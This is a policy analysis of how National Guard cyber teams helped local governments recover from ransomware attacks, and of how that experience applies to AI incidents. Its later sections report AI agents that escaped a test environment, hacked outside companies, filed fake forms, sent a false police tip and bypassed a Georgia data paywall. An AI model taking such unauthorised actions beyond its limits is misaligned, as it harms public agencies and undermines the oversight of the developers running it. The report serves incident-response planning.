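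The Guard mainly contributed extra trained people. Their work took skill, but much of it consisted of tasks the city needed done thousands of times. If an AI agent had broken in, the city would still have had to check its machines and replace its passwords. Investigating the intrusion would change much more, and in Saint Paul, Moxfive and the FBI did most of that work. The mission is therefore good evidence that Guard teams can speed up the practical side of recovery, but much weaker evidence that they could work out what an AI agent had done.

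The mission was also smaller than its headcount and length suggest. Carter's letter of thanks says that 34 members served over the 17 days, but only 13 were there at the start. Nine more came on 4 August, and the other 12 must have arrived at some point after 30 July. If nobody went home early, the total was between about 330 and 500 person-days, compared with 578 if all 34 had been there throughout. At $425 per person per day, the rate in the earlier example of a 20-person team, that would have cost the state roughly $140,000 to $210,000.

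### Costs, results and the missing evaluation

The city itself spent much more. Its unplanned recovery costs came to $2.5 million, including more than $2 million for services, according to Hoodline's *Cyber Shakedown Sticks St. Paul With $2.5 Million Cleanup Tab* (2026), which relays reporting by the television station KSTP. A city that calls in the Guard should still expect to pay for contractors. Walz approved $1.2 million in state disaster assistance for the recovery. The $2.5 million covers only the immediate response, and Carter proposed at least $1 million more for cybersecurity in the 2026 budget, MeriTalk SLG reported.

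It is hard to judge how much difference the Guard made. Carter wrote to the adjutant general that the partnership had been "essential", and the city told legislators that the Guard had accelerated its recovery. In the Minnesota National Guard's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), Morgan said the plan "worked exactly how we thought it would". These are the views of the people who ran the response, and none of them estimated how long recovery would have taken without the Guard.

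The city and the Guard were also unusually close. Stefanie Horvath, the city's chief information security officer, is an assistant adjutant general in the Minnesota Guard, though Morgan said Horvath was working on the attack as a civilian. This dual role may well have made cooperation easier, but it also makes the city's praise less independent. Few counties could expect a Guard general to run their computer security.

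An independent evaluation could settle some of this, but none seems to be public. The coordination cell's slides mention a "comprehensive post-mortem" by the Guard, but the Guard does not appear to have released it. The city was finishing its after-action report in March 2026. A state that wants to copy Minnesota should ask the Guard and the city for their findings, especially on which tasks took longer than planned and how many Guard members were waiting for work.

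Some of the later evidence makes the response look less successful than the speeches did. The city had restored only 75% of its systems by 22 October, almost three months after the attack. Two weeks into the response, Wascalus said that staff were finding no evidence of stolen data but cautioned that the investigation was unfinished, according to CBS News' *St. Paul officials say city systems will start coming online*. Shortly afterwards, the attackers published files stolen from the city.

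The attackers had taken 43 gigabytes of the city's 153 terabytes, or about 0.03%. Almost a year later, Saint Paul disclosed in its *Cyber Incident Report* (2026) that the files held personal details of 12,484 people, including Social Security numbers. The delay doesn't count against the Guard's team, which was not in charge of the forensic work, but it shows how long a victim may have to wait to learn what it has lost.

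Critics at the time mostly objected to how little the city was telling people. Mannix and Albertson-Grove report in *Digital assault that shut down St. Paul services was a ransomware attack* that Kaohly Vang Her, a state representative running against Carter for mayor, called for transparency. The city told legislators that it could not publicly discuss forensic evidence or who was responsible because of the criminal investigation. Officials planning for an AI incident should expect the same tension between transparency and a criminal investigation, and a developer's lawyers may add to it.

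### Winona County and Nebraska in 2026

Winona County suffered two ransomware attacks in less than three months. The La Crosse Tribune (2026) reported that the county announced the first on 23 January 2026 and declared a local emergency. The second began on Monday 6 April and continued overnight. By the next day the county had asked for the Guard and Walz had signed the order. The same steps had taken four days in Saint Paul, whose example may have made officials in Winona quicker to ask.

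The county's preliminary investigation suggested that a different criminal carried out the second attack, according to CBS News' *Minnesota National Guard deployed to help Winona County after cyberattack*. The damage seems to have been limited to the county government. The Record's *Minnesota sends National Guard after local cyberattack* reported that the mayor of the city of Winona said the effects on city operations were minimal.

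After the Guard arrived, county staff were still doing many jobs by hand. Residents could reach 911, but the offices for driver and vehicle services and vital records, such as birth certificates, were not working. Ben Klinger, the county's emergency management director, said that taking parts of the network offline early had protected critical systems, according to FOX 9's *Winona County works to fully restore services following ransomware attack*. Guard members were helping to strengthen the network against another attack. Officials could not yet confirm whether the attackers had leaked personal information. Neither the county nor the Guard seems to have published a departure date for the team or an account of the results, so Winona is better evidence of a fast request than of a successful recovery.

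One report, Rowe's *Minnesota Deploys National Guard Cyber Forces After Attack on Local Government Systems*, places a Minnesota deployment in Mower County instead. As in Winona, the county it describes asked for help after an attack and received Guard cyber forces from Walz. Walz's order and the Guard's video interview with Morgan, listed as *Winona County cyber attack* (Brown, 2026), name only Winona County as the victim. Rowe probably named the wrong county, and counting Mower as a third call-up would require better evidence.

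Nebraska moved even faster after the breach in North Platte and Lincoln County. The outage began on the morning of Friday 9 October 2026, and news of Governor Pillen's emergency proclamation came out the same day. Topping reported that every county phone line was down, including the sheriff's office line, but that 911 and the phones at North Platte's public safety building still worked. The city's bus service moved its main number to a cellphone.

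The proclamation left the deployment to the adjutant general, according to KFAB's *Nebraska Governor Signs Emergency Proclamation After Cyber Security Incident* (2026). Officials do not appear to have published how many people went, what they did, what caused the breach or when services returned. Few people may have gone, since the Army Guard planned for Nebraska to have only part of a protection team.

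### Deciding when the team should leave

Walz's order for Winona County stays in force until "the emergency conditions caused by the cyberattack subside" or someone rescinds it. That wording is flexible, but it sets no end date and no test for deciding when the emergency is over. The victim and the Guard should agree on their own tests on the first day and check them every week.

The activation criteria are a sensible place to start. If the victim's staff and contractors can now handle the remaining work, the reason for calling the Guard has gone, even if many systems are still down. Before the team leaves, the victim should be able to answer yes to four questions:

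- Has the team finished its agreed tasks, or is what remains small enough for local staff?
- Can essential services run without Guard members, by hand if necessary?
- Does each unfinished job have a named owner, including watching for alerts at night?
- Have the investigators stopped finding signs that the intruder is still inside?

Saint Paul did well on the first three. The Guard left two days after the main password event, when it had finished most of its installation work. City staff and contractors took over the monitoring and the remaining devices, and the city opened a room in City Hall for employees who had missed their appointments. It also set a measurable target of completing 95% of devices before fully restoring services.

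The fourth question was harder to answer. The Guard left on 14 August, six days before Moxfive certified the email system, and the certificate covered only the city's Microsoft systems. Leaving then still looks reasonable. The city had months of work ahead testing old applications and restoring them one at a time, and some were so outdated that it replaced them. That work needs people who know the city's software, and it would be a poor use of soldiers with other jobs to return to.

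A team that stays too long costs the state money and can let the victim put off hiring the staff it needs, but a team that leaves too early may have to come back. Winona County's two attacks came about ten weeks apart. There is no public evidence that a poor recovery from the first attack led to the second, but the two attacks are a good reason to fix known weaknesses before the last team members leave.

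The team doesn't have to leave all at once. Members who came to install software can go home when they finish, while three or four stay another week to help with monitoring. The governor can keep the order in force briefly after the team leaves, so that the adjutant general can send people back without a new order. At the handover, the team should go through its record of changes with the staff who will take over.

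An AI agent would make the fourth question even harder. The agent may be running on computers somewhere else, so a clean network doesn't prove that it has stopped. The victim should ask the developer, or whoever was running the agent, to confirm in writing that they have shut it down and to list every system it reached. If nobody can identify them, the best available test may be to monitor closely for perhaps two weeks and see no new activity. Local staff or a contractor can do that monitoring, with the Guard on call.

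## Helping many places at once: Louisiana and Texas in 2019

In Minnesota, the Guard helped one victim at a time. In 2019, Louisiana and Texas each sent Guard members to help a group of small public bodies under attack, many of which had almost no technical staff. These responses are a closer model for an AI incident that spreads, such as an agent that gets into several counties' networks in one weekend.

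Colorado had already shown that a governor could treat a cyberattack as a disaster. In February 2018 its transportation department put a test server on the internet with default security settings, and attackers broke in within two days. The state's technicians fought the ransomware for ten days, until it began to spread again. Governor Hickenlooper declared an emergency on 1 March. Emergency managers then took over scheduling shifts, arranging meals and setting priorities, and workers from other states helped rebuild machines (McNeil, 2019, *What Colorado learned from treating a cyberattack like a disaster*). The Guard's experts met the state's team twice a day, according to TechTarget's *Colorado CISO details SamSam ransomware attack, recovery*.

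According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *CDOT Cyber Incident After-Action Report* (2019), recovery took about four weeks, not the two that Dugas gives. The report mainly credits offline backups, a divided network that confined the ransomware to one department, and a single command group, and it doesn't single out the Guard.

### Louisiana: schools, state agencies and New Orleans

Louisiana's first victims were school systems preparing for a new school year. Monroe's city schools reported a disruption on 8 July 2019. On 21 July, an "electronic virus" disabled phones and other systems at schools in Sabine Parish (a parish is Louisiana's version of a county), StateScoop reported. State officials said they learned on 23 July that the school systems had been attacked, according to Campus Safety's *Louisiana Governor Declares Statewide Cybersecurity Emergency* (2019). Governor John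 Bel Edwards declared a statewide emergency the next day.

The declaration let local bodies call on the Guard, the State Police and the state's technology office. Louisiana had never before activated emergency support for a cyberattack, according to THE Journal's *Louisiana Issues State Emergency Declaration in Response to District Data Breaches* (2019). But it had prepared for one by setting up a cyber response team in 2017, as Texas A&M researchers note in HSToday's *After the Ransomware Attacks*.

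Officials described the Guard's work only in general terms. Guard members joined state experts to restore the school networks, and Kenneth Donnelly, who ran the state's cybersecurity commission, told Soucy that they finished before classes began.

Accounts of how many school systems needed help range from three to 11. The Office of the Governor of Louisiana named three parishes on 24 July: Sabine, Morehouse and Ouachita. The National Guard Bureau's *Guard cyber teams called in to get schools, agencies back online* (2019) later reported 11 districts. By November, Donnelly's count was five parishes and 54 schools.

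These figures probably measure different things. Three parishes had known infections on the day of the declaration, and the count was five after a full investigation. The Guard's figure of 11 covers the districts it helped bring back online, some of which may have disconnected as a precaution. Parishes and districts also don't match exactly. Monroe's schools are in Ouachita Parish, which would explain why the Associated Press (2019) listed the city where the governor's office listed the parish. Five parishes and 54 schools seems the best measure of the damage.

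Donnelly also said the response had saved seven other parishes from severe harm, partly thanks to the Guard. The state had declared the emergency early so that it could take preventive measures elsewhere as well as contain the attacks. The claim is plausible, because once responders know what the malware looks like in one district, others can search for the same traces and disconnect infected machines before the encryption starts. But it depends on attackers having already got into those seven parishes, or being about to, and Donnelly offered no public evidence of that. If the claim is true, the warning may have done more good than the repairs. An earlier warning might have helped even more, because two weeks passed between Monroe's disruption and the state's discovery of the attacks.

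In their accounts, the officials don't say how many Guard members took part, how many days they worked or how much their work cost. The emergency order was due to run until 21 August, four weeks after Edwards signed it, but the teams may have stayed for a shorter or longer time.

By mid-November the same responders were already working on two more attacks in Louisiana, according to Donnelly. Later that month ransomware struck the state government. The state's technology office shut down servers to contain it, and motor vehicle offices had to close. Edwards signed a second emergency order, according to StateScoop's *Minnesota governor activates National Guard amid St. Paul cyberattack*.

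The City of New Orleans (2019) announced in July that its systems were intact, but on 13 December it had to switch off its computers, and Guard members joined the recovery. These two victims were large organisations with their own technology staff, so they had more in common with Saint Paul than with a rural school district. The difficulty for the Guard was that these incidents came so soon after the others. A state can't assume that its cyber team will be rested, or even available, when another incident occurs.

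### Jackson County, Texas: a slow first call-up

Texas dealt with a smaller attack before its large one. On 28 May 2019 a dispatcher in Jackson County, a rural county of about 14,000 people, had trouble logging in. Ransomware had encrypted the county's computers, and the attackers wanted $362,000. When an administrator logged in to the backup system, the login triggered a hidden program that seemed to destroy the backups within minutes. The next day an FBI agent plugged a device into a server to copy its memory, and the malware wiped the device.

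*Jackson County Cyber Disaster 2019* (Sklar, 2020) gives the dates of the response. Jill Sklar, who headed the county government as county judge, declared a disaster on 31 May, and the county asked for the Guard on 3 June. The state approved the request on 5 June, officials visited on 7 June, and the county signed an agreement with the Texas Military Department, the Guard's parent agency, on 9 June. A team of eight arrived the next day, 13 days after the attack.

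Texas's adjutant general, Tracy Norris, remembered this very differently, telling Soucy that people were there "within 12 hours". Norris may have been counting from the final signature. The county's dated record is more reliable, and Andy Bennett, then the state's deputy chief information security officer, confirms in *Troubling Times* (Bennett, 2019) that getting the contracts signed took almost a week. An agreement drafted in advance might have saved several of those days.

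The team spent its first five days restoring patrol-car video, the courts' financial software and land records, and traced the attack to a phishing email. When it left on 14 June, the county was still working at about half its normal capacity. Sklar negotiated more help, and a team of eight returned on 24 June to rebuild the network properly. The new design separated the county's offices so that an infection in one would not easily spread to the rest. Guard members and contractors cleaned 85 old machines and set up 31 new ones.

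Sklar said they did six months of work in 15 days. The total was more than 2,000 hours, including hours worked by the county's IT contractors. The backups they restored dated from August 2018 and, for the sheriff's office, March 2019.

Norris also said that the attackers who hit Texas in August tried to attack Jackson County too but could not get past its firewall, largely because of the Guard's earlier work. If so, a recovery mission prevented a second emergency. But the article that quotes Norris dates the August attack to June, so the claim needs better support.

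### The attack of 16 August 2019

Early on Friday 16 August, attackers broke into TSM Consulting Services, a Texas company that managed local governments' computers remotely. They used its screen-sharing and remote administration tools to reach its customers and encrypted the files of 23 local bodies. The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Texas city coped after debilitating ransomware hack* (2021) linked the attackers to REvil, a criminal group based in Russia.

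*An Inside View of a Ransomware Attack Response and Recovery* (Dzimiela and Jennex, 2023) reports that TSM was a one-person business, so the victims' usual source of help was one person facing 23 emergencies at once. TSM's client list was also encrypted, so the state could not use it to find out who was at risk.

The Texas Department of Information Resources (DIR), the state's technology agency, led the response. Its director, Amanda Crawford, described the first hours to a Senate committee in *What States, Locals, and the Business Community Should Know and Do* (Crawford, 2020). She said DIR received a first report covering eight local governments at 8:36 that morning, and 11 more reports in the next two hours. At about 10:30, it learned that the attack had disabled the computer system that one city used to monitor and distribute its water.

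State officials changed their view of the attack because it had affected the water system. Crawford called the governor's office, and shortly after 11:00 Governor Greg Abbott declared Texas's first statewide disaster over a cyberattack. By noon, state and federal responders were working together in an underground operations centre that Texas normally uses for hurricanes. At 2:30 they held a conference call with all the potential victims. Meanwhile, the city's workers ran the water supply by hand, and its purity was never in danger.

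### Finding and ranking the victims

By noon on Saturday 17 August the state had identified and ranked all the victims, Crawford said. That list may have been less certain than it sounds. Nancy Rainosek, the state's chief information security officer, told the Associated Press that officials had to phone around, and that one place said it was unaffected, then told them days later that it had been hit.

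Bennett's slides list complexity and safety as the criteria for the ranking, but not how officials weighed them. The water system is an obvious example of a safety problem. Complexity presumably meant how hard a network would be to repair without outside help. Lubbock County, the only large victim, isolated the attack and recovered within hours, according to Dzimiela and Jennex, so sending it a Guard team would have been a waste.

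A state that expects to rank victims should decide on its questions beforehand. Three would probably be enough for the first day:

- Is anyone in danger, or soon likely to be?
- Can the service run by hand, and for how long?
- Does the victim have staff or a contractor who can start repairs now?

The answers will change, so officials need to ask again each day. Keeping one small team in reserve would let the state help a victim that is discovered late.

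If an AI agent broke into many networks, responders would struggle to identify the victims, as they did when TSM's client list was encrypted. The developer's records might be the quickest way to find out which systems the agent had entered. A state without access to those records would have to rely on phone calls, with the same risk of missing someone.

The ranking determined where teams went first. DIR's two accounts differ on when teams had reached every place. Crawford testified that they had done so by the end of Sunday 18 August, but the Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas-Sized Attack Gets Texas-Sized Response* (2020), submitted for an award five months later, gives 20 August. Dzimiela's team reached its city on Monday 19 August, and another Guard team travelled for more than ten hours. Perhaps someone else had briefly visited each place by Sunday. The safer date for planning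 is 20 August, because it allows time for the people who did the repairs to arrive.

### Inside one small city

Casey Dzimiela, a member of a Texas Air Guard cyber squadron, was on a regular drill weekend when rumours of the attack spread at lunchtime on Saturday. By evening Dzimiela was on state active duty in a team of four. The team travelled on Sunday and started work on Monday morning in a city of about 10,000 people, which Dzimiela does not name.

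The city had about 25 employees, fewer than 100 computers and a few servers, most of them running software more than ten years old. The server room also held the office cat's litter box. Some users had no password, and the city had no proper backups.

For most of the first day, the team did on-site work for the operations centre, installing remote tools, sending back logs and trying to copy a machine's memory for the FBI. By the close of business the state had decided not to pay the ransom, and the team switched to restoring services. It then wiped and rebuilt the whole network in case the attackers still controlled its administrator accounts.

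Dzimiela rebuilt the servers while two colleagues worked on desktop computers and the senior member dealt with the operations centre. None of this required rare skills, but some of it was new to the team. Dzimiela was used to servers that another team had already set up, and learned parts of the job from online guides. The team had not brought equipment for reloading many computers at once, so they carried USB drives from desk to desk. They also had to wait for TSM, which was getting the same questions from about 20 other places. TSM eventually wrote instructions it could send to all of them.

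After several days without any services, city leaders knew which ones mattered most, and they helped set the order of repairs. The ransomware had encrypted almost every ordinary file on the servers, and the Guard could not recover them. Database files survived because they were in use when the ransomware ran. When the team's orders ended, most of the office computers were working again. The team left passwords and instructions for the local administrator, who would install the less urgent programs later. The city still had no reliable backup system, which was the weakness most likely to hurt it in another attack.

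This is one responder's memory of one site, published almost four years later, and other teams may have had better equipment or an easier job. It is still the most useful account of the Texas response for planning another, because it shows how much of the work was ordinary office IT done under pressure. A state could prepare for that work cheaply by packing imaging equipment, spare drives and common software in advance.

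### Who did what

Crawford's testimony and the award submission divide the work as follows:

| Organisation | Main work |
|---|---|
| DIR | Led the response |
| Texas Division of Emergency Management | Ran the operations centre, handled logistics and kept in touch with local officials |
| Texas Military Department, including the Guard | Repaired systems on site |
| Texas A&M University System | Analysed the malware, assessed the damage, helped on site and supplied endpoint detection software |
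| Private contractors, some of them volunteers | Repaired systems on site |
| Texas Department of Public Safety | Collected evidence from infected machines |
| FBI | Led the criminal investigation |
| US Department of Homeland Security | Analysed the malware |

DIR, a civilian agency, set the priorities throughout, and Guard teams took tasks from the operations centre. The centre gave responders a secure chat app and a shared system for tracking work. StateScoop's *How Texas used its disaster playbook after a huge ransomware attack* reports that Rainosek also praised the centre's catering.

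Working with federal agencies was harder. Crawford said that confusion over roles had led to misunderstandings with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. The criminal investigation also stopped Texas from sharing details of the attack beyond a small group of trusted people, even though other governments could have used those details to protect themselves.

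The number of Guard members who took part is uncertain. The National Guard Bureau said nearly 40 in August, and Norris said about 50 in November. The lower figure may leave out members in headquarters jobs or people who joined late. Norris said it took about two weeks to get everything back to normal, but according to DIR's timeline, the Texas Military Department sent its people on 17 August and stood them down on 24 August, an eight-day deployment.

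In its award submission, DIR says that the state's military forces made it possible to put people "at each locality" by the fourth day. HSToday, citing a Texas Military Department document, reports that the department sent seven teams to seven municipalities. Guard teams probably did the long repair jobs in those seven places, while Texas A&M and contractors handled most of the other 16.

### The 2017 plan and Senate Bill 64

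Texas had spent two years preparing. In 2017 its legislature passed House Bill 8, which required DIR to write a statewide plan for cyber incidents. The existing plan dated from 2013, and nobody had tested it. DIR wrote the new one with the emergency managers, the Department of Public Safety and the Texas Military Department, and they trained and held exercises together. DIR also negotiated a contract that let any local government use a security company without paying a retainer. The company's staff had already passed background checks.

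Crawford listed a second law, the Texas Legislature's Senate Bill 64 (*An Act relating to cybersecurity for information resources*), among the state's preparations. It added "cybersecurity event" to the legal definition of a disaster and let the governor order the National Guard to help the Texas State Guard, a separate volunteer force under the governor, defend the state's "cyber operations".

But Senate Bill 64 took effect on 1 September 2019, two weeks after the attack, so it can't have been the basis for Abbott's declaration or the Guard's deployment. Todd Kimbriel, the state's chief information officer, told a conference that a 2017 law had extended the governor's disaster powers to cyberattacks. Kimbriel may have mixed up the two laws, because the House Research Organization's *Revising state agency information resources cybersecurity requirements* (2019) attributes that extension to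 Senate Bill 64. Abbott probably relied on the older definition, which already covered severe damage from "any natural or man-made cause".

That broad wording is useful for AI incidents. An intrusion by an AI agent would probably count as a cybersecurity event, but software that sends ambulances to the wrong addresses might not. In Texas the governor could still argue that the failure was a man-made cause of severe harm. States whose laws cover only a fixed list of disasters should consider adding similar general wording.

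### What "operational" meant, and what it cost

By 20 August about a quarter of the victims had moved from emergency response to recovery. On 23 August, a week after the attack, DIR declared all 23 sites "operational" and cleared for recovery.

This meant they could open for business without the state's help, which is far short of being fully rebuilt. Bennett compared the responders to firefighters who put out the fire and boarded up some windows, then left the owners to rebuild. On 9 September, more than three weeks after the attack, only a little over half of the victims were back to normal, according to Smart Cities Dive (2019). Many were still rebuilding or replacing systems in October. Some data was never recovered. Graham lost hundreds of police body-camera videos, and in 2021 officials in Borger were still finding that old reports were missing.

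Crawford told senators in February 2020 that the state's own costs came to about one-tenth of the $2.5 million ransom demand, or roughly $250,000. Rainosek later said "less than half", according to MeriTalk's *Beating back an international ransomware attack Texas style*. Both can be true, but the vaguer figure may mean that more bills had come in. At the $425 a day used earlier, 40 to 50 Guard members for eight days would cost between $136,000 and $170,000, more than half of Crawford's total.

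Neither figure includes what the 23 victims spent on rebuilding, which DIR was still adding up when Crawford testified. The comparison with the ransom therefore makes the response look cheaper than it was. It is also a poor test of whether refusing to pay was wise, since a city that pays still has to clean its network and may not get all its files back.

### How much was due to the Guard?

Nobody can measure the Guard's contribution in 2019 precisely, because there was no comparison group of similar places that suffered the same attack and got all the same help except the Guard's. Most of the accounts also come from agencies that took part, and one of DIR's was an award entry.

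The plan and the operations centre contributed most to the speed of the first two days. DIR knew whom to call, and emergency managers already had contacts in every district. Guard members didn't reach Dzimiela's city until the fourth day. By then the state had found and ranked the victims and knew what the malware looked like. Jackson County, which got help from the same military department only ten weeks earlier, had waited a week after asking for it, mainly because of paperwork. The statewide disaster declaration and the practice gained in Jackson County probably both helped speed up the August response.

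Whether a city recovered its data depended mostly on its backups. Borger had paid for a remote backup service and restored most city services within days, but its police department kept its files locally and lost access to old incident reports. A Guard team could rebuild a server in either case, but it could restore only data that had been backed up. The networks were also small, and TSM had set them up in much the same way, so a solution for one site often worked at the next. A week would have been far too short for a city the size of Saint Paul.

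The Guard's clearest contribution was repair work in places that had nobody else able to do it. Dzimiela's city had one administrator with limited training and a contractor who could not cope. Four people rebuilt most of its network in less than a week, which the city probably could not have done alone.

Contractors might have managed the August response in Texas without the Guard. When ransomware hit Potter County, Texas, earlier in 2019, the county hired a security company to clean up and didn't call the Guard, though it still spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on overtime to re-enter data because its backups were poor. In August, contractors were already repairing systems beside the Guard, but we don't know whether the state could have found another 40 qualified people over a weekend. If so, the Guard mainly saved money or effort, but if not, several cities would probably have waited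 days or weeks longer without it.

DIR declared all the places operational by the same Friday, including the seven that had Guard teams and the 16 that apparently did not. This does not show how much the Guard helped, because the state sent its teams to the worst-hit places first. The Guard could have made a large difference in the hardest cases or very little.

A state could learn much more from the next attack of this kind at almost no cost. It should write down its ranking before teams leave, then record who went to each site, how many hours they worked and when each service returned. Evaluators could then compare the last few places to get a Guard team with the first few that did not get one. Those places would have had similar damage when they were ranked, so a clear difference in how fast they recovered would be fairly good evidence of how much the Guard helped.

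## Matching Guard skills to each kind of AI incident

No governor appears to have called up the Guard for an incident that an AI system caused, and nobody seems to have published a plan for doing so. Guard teams may already have responded to attacks by criminals who used AI without knowing it, since victims seldom learn what tools an attacker used. For the other three kinds of AI incident, the case for using the Guard rests on analogy with ransomware.

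The analogy holds for only some tasks. In this table, "can do" means a typical team has the skills and would have the access once the owner consents. "Can help" means someone else has to lead or finish the task.

| Task | AI-assisted attack | Agent intrusion | AI service failure | AI facility incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise | Can help, but local staff usually notice first | Can help find the intrusion, but may not be able to tell that an agent caused it | Lacks the knowledge; the service's own staff notice first | Lacks access; the company has to tell the state |
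| Contain | Can do | Can do on the victim's network, but can't stop the agent | Can help the service switch to working by hand | Lacks access |
| Preserve evidence | Can help | Can help with the victim's logs; the developer holds the rest | Can help save local records; the supplier holds the rest | Lacks access |
| Identify the system | Can help, but this can usually wait | Lacks access to the developer's records | Lacks knowledge of the supplier's software | Lacks access; the company probably knows already |
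| Restore | Can do | Can do | Can help with computers and networks, but not with the AI software | Can help victims outside the company |
| Inform the public | Can help civilian officials with facts | Can help civilian officials with facts | Can help civilian officials with facts | Can add little |

The analogy is strongest for restoring a victim's computers. A server that an intruder has altered needs to be wiped, rebuilt and given new passwords, whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent.

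The comparison with ransomware is weaker for tasks that depend on knowing what happened. Ransomware victims have much of the evidence on their own machines, but after an intrusion by an AI agent, the developer usually has the fullest logs and can stop the agent fastest. An AI system can also reach many places at once and work faster than a human gang. Local staff may spend days unsure whether they are dealing with a criminal, an agent or a faulty update.

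### AI-assisted attacks

Criminals who use AI mostly do what criminals did before, but faster and with fewer people. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, describes cases of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. It argues that the greater danger is attackers working faster and more widely, with fewer resources, at every stage of an attack, rather than AI finding new flaws on a large scale. Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, so its cases are better evidence of how attackers use AI than of how often they do.

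The attacks' extra speed matters most for the Guard. A trained team might well detect and remove an intruder, but only if the team were already there. Guard members reached Saint Paul within hours of a formal request but took days to reach one Texas city. If an attack can finish in an afternoon, a plan that relies on the Guard for initial containment will probably fail, so local staff or a monitoring contractor will have to do that work.

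Once a team arrives, its work should be close to what Guard members did in Saint Paul and Texas. The state should also search for victims who haven't called yet, because an attacker using AI may have entered other networks in the same way.

Responders can usually wait to identify the AI model the attackers used, since knowing it doesn't change the order of repairs. Identifying it becomes urgent if the attack is still under way and the model runs on its developer's own computers, because the developer can then close the attackers' account.

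### Agent intrusions

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI system it was testing had broken out of its test environment and hacked into another technology company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026). The victim was Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. GovAI, an AI governance think tank, notes in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that the investigations that followed were voluntary and limited, and left important questions unanswered.

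A county in Hugging Face's position might find an intruder but no ransom demand. Its staff might reasonably suspect a foreign government, and they probably could not tell from their own logs that the intruder came from a company's test.

The federal agencies NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) have since tried to define this kind of event in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), their voluntary guidance for developers. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator set. They don't treat a criminal tricking the agent with hidden instructions as the main cause of a control incident.

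In this scheme, the AI system is the source of a control incident, while a computer system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. A county with an intruder in its network has a cybersecurity incident whether or not an AI system is the source. The source matters later, when the state decides whether to ask the developer to stop its own agent, suspend a customer's account, or help trace a criminal.

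**Recognising the intrusion** may be the hardest task. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three outside companies earlier in the year, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the intrusions had gone undetected. A county with one part-time technician would probably have missed them too. Guard members can search for signs of an intruder, but someone has to suspect an intrusion before the governor can send a team.

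The developer may therefore be the first to know about an incident. Anthropic began reviewing its records on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. It identified the three incidents on Friday and tried to notify the victims on Monday, though its account suggests that it reached only two of them. Although four days from review to warning is fast for a company's lawyers, a county whose emergency dispatch has failed would need a warning sooner.

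**Containing an agent** requires action both on the victim's network and where the agent is running. Guard members can disconnect a county's machines and disable stolen accounts, but the agent keeps running elsewhere and may try another way in. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the session ended only when the model had used up its computing budget, according to SecurityWeek. Defenders on the victim's network could not have known how much of that budget was left.

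**Evidence** is also split between the developer's records and local logs, and the developer can miss some of its own. Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did during tests. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. The company found them in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and identified a fourth incident, from January. State officials should treat a developer's first list of victims as provisional and send the developer times, network addresses and account names from local logs to search for.

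A Guard team is well placed to collect that information, and it can restore the victim's systems afterwards. It can help much less with harm outside the network. NIST, NSA and CISA mention agents that might operate physical equipment or make payments without permission. A water utility's engineers would have to check the equipment for damage, and a bank would have to try to reverse the payments.

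### The October 2026 disclosures

Most of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 left nothing for a Guard team to repair. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the company described four categories of unintended behaviour, including running commands through basic software flaws, submitting forms and getting round restrictions on public data. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic did not name them because some of those affected asked it not to, but the names of several soon became public.

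In Virginia, agents submitted fake public-records requests on the Department of Education's website. Abigail Spanberger said in the Governor of Virginia's *October Releases* (2026) that the state understood the agents had not accessed sensitive information. In Philadelphia, a model sent the police a false tip about a homicide. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that another model submitted one visa application to the State Department in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them.

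Endpoint detection software would not have flagged any of this, since submitting a form on a public website is normal traffic. The harm was wasted time and, in Philadelphia, the risk that detectives would follow a false lead. Nobody lost a service, so none of these incidents would meet Minnesota's criteria for calling the Guard. The agencies mainly needed someone to tell them which submissions were false.

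These incidents took months to detect and report. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the false tip arrived in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. The State Department learned of the May application about five months after it was made.

Georgia's case was closer to an intrusion, and the facts are still in dispute. An Anthropic spokesperson said that a model working on an internal statistics project, without being asked, requested a token to query a dashboard whose information the state normally sells. Curi and Isenstadt reported in *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* (2026) that Georgia officials and the company agreed the model had bypassed a paywall. But the Georgia secretary of state's office said the information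 was available free through its Data Hub, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026).

*Artificial intelligence bot accesses Georgia voting data* (Wickert and Groves, 2026) reports that both sides agree the model did not touch individual voter records. A Guard analyst could have helped compare the state's server logs with Anthropic's account, but that would take one person perhaps a day, and the state's election technicians could probably do it.

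Telling the public was harder. Anthropic informed Georgia and the White House weeks before the news came out, and federal officials pressed the state to announce it sooner, a source told Curi and Isenstadt. With an election days away, a late announcement could damage trust more than the incident itself. A state plan should specify who announces an incident when the developer, the victim and the federal government all know about it.

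### AI service failures

If an AI system that sorts emergency calls starts sending ambulances to the wrong addresses, dispatchers or ambulance crews will notice before any computer specialist does. They should be able to switch the system off without waiting for a diagnosis. A Guard team could then help set up the computers, phone lines and network connections needed to dispatch by hand, much as Guard members in Saint Paul helped restore police access to dispatch.

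Evidence is easy to lose at this stage because the supplier will naturally want to install a corrected version. Someone should first save the calls that went wrong, the system's answers and the version number. Guard members can help with the local copies, but county staff can also do this if it is in their plan.

Finding the cause is mostly a job for the supplier. It may have built its product on another company's model, so an unannounced change to that model could have caused the failure. The county, the supplier and the developer might then each hold part of the record. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. Until someone defines these responsibilities nationally, a county has to define them in its purchase contract.

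Restoring the service may mean going back to an older version of the AI system or keeping it off for months. Guard members can make sure the servers work, but they can't certify that the software now sorts calls correctly. The supplier should test the software on the calls that failed, and the people who run the dispatch centre should decide whether to trust it again.

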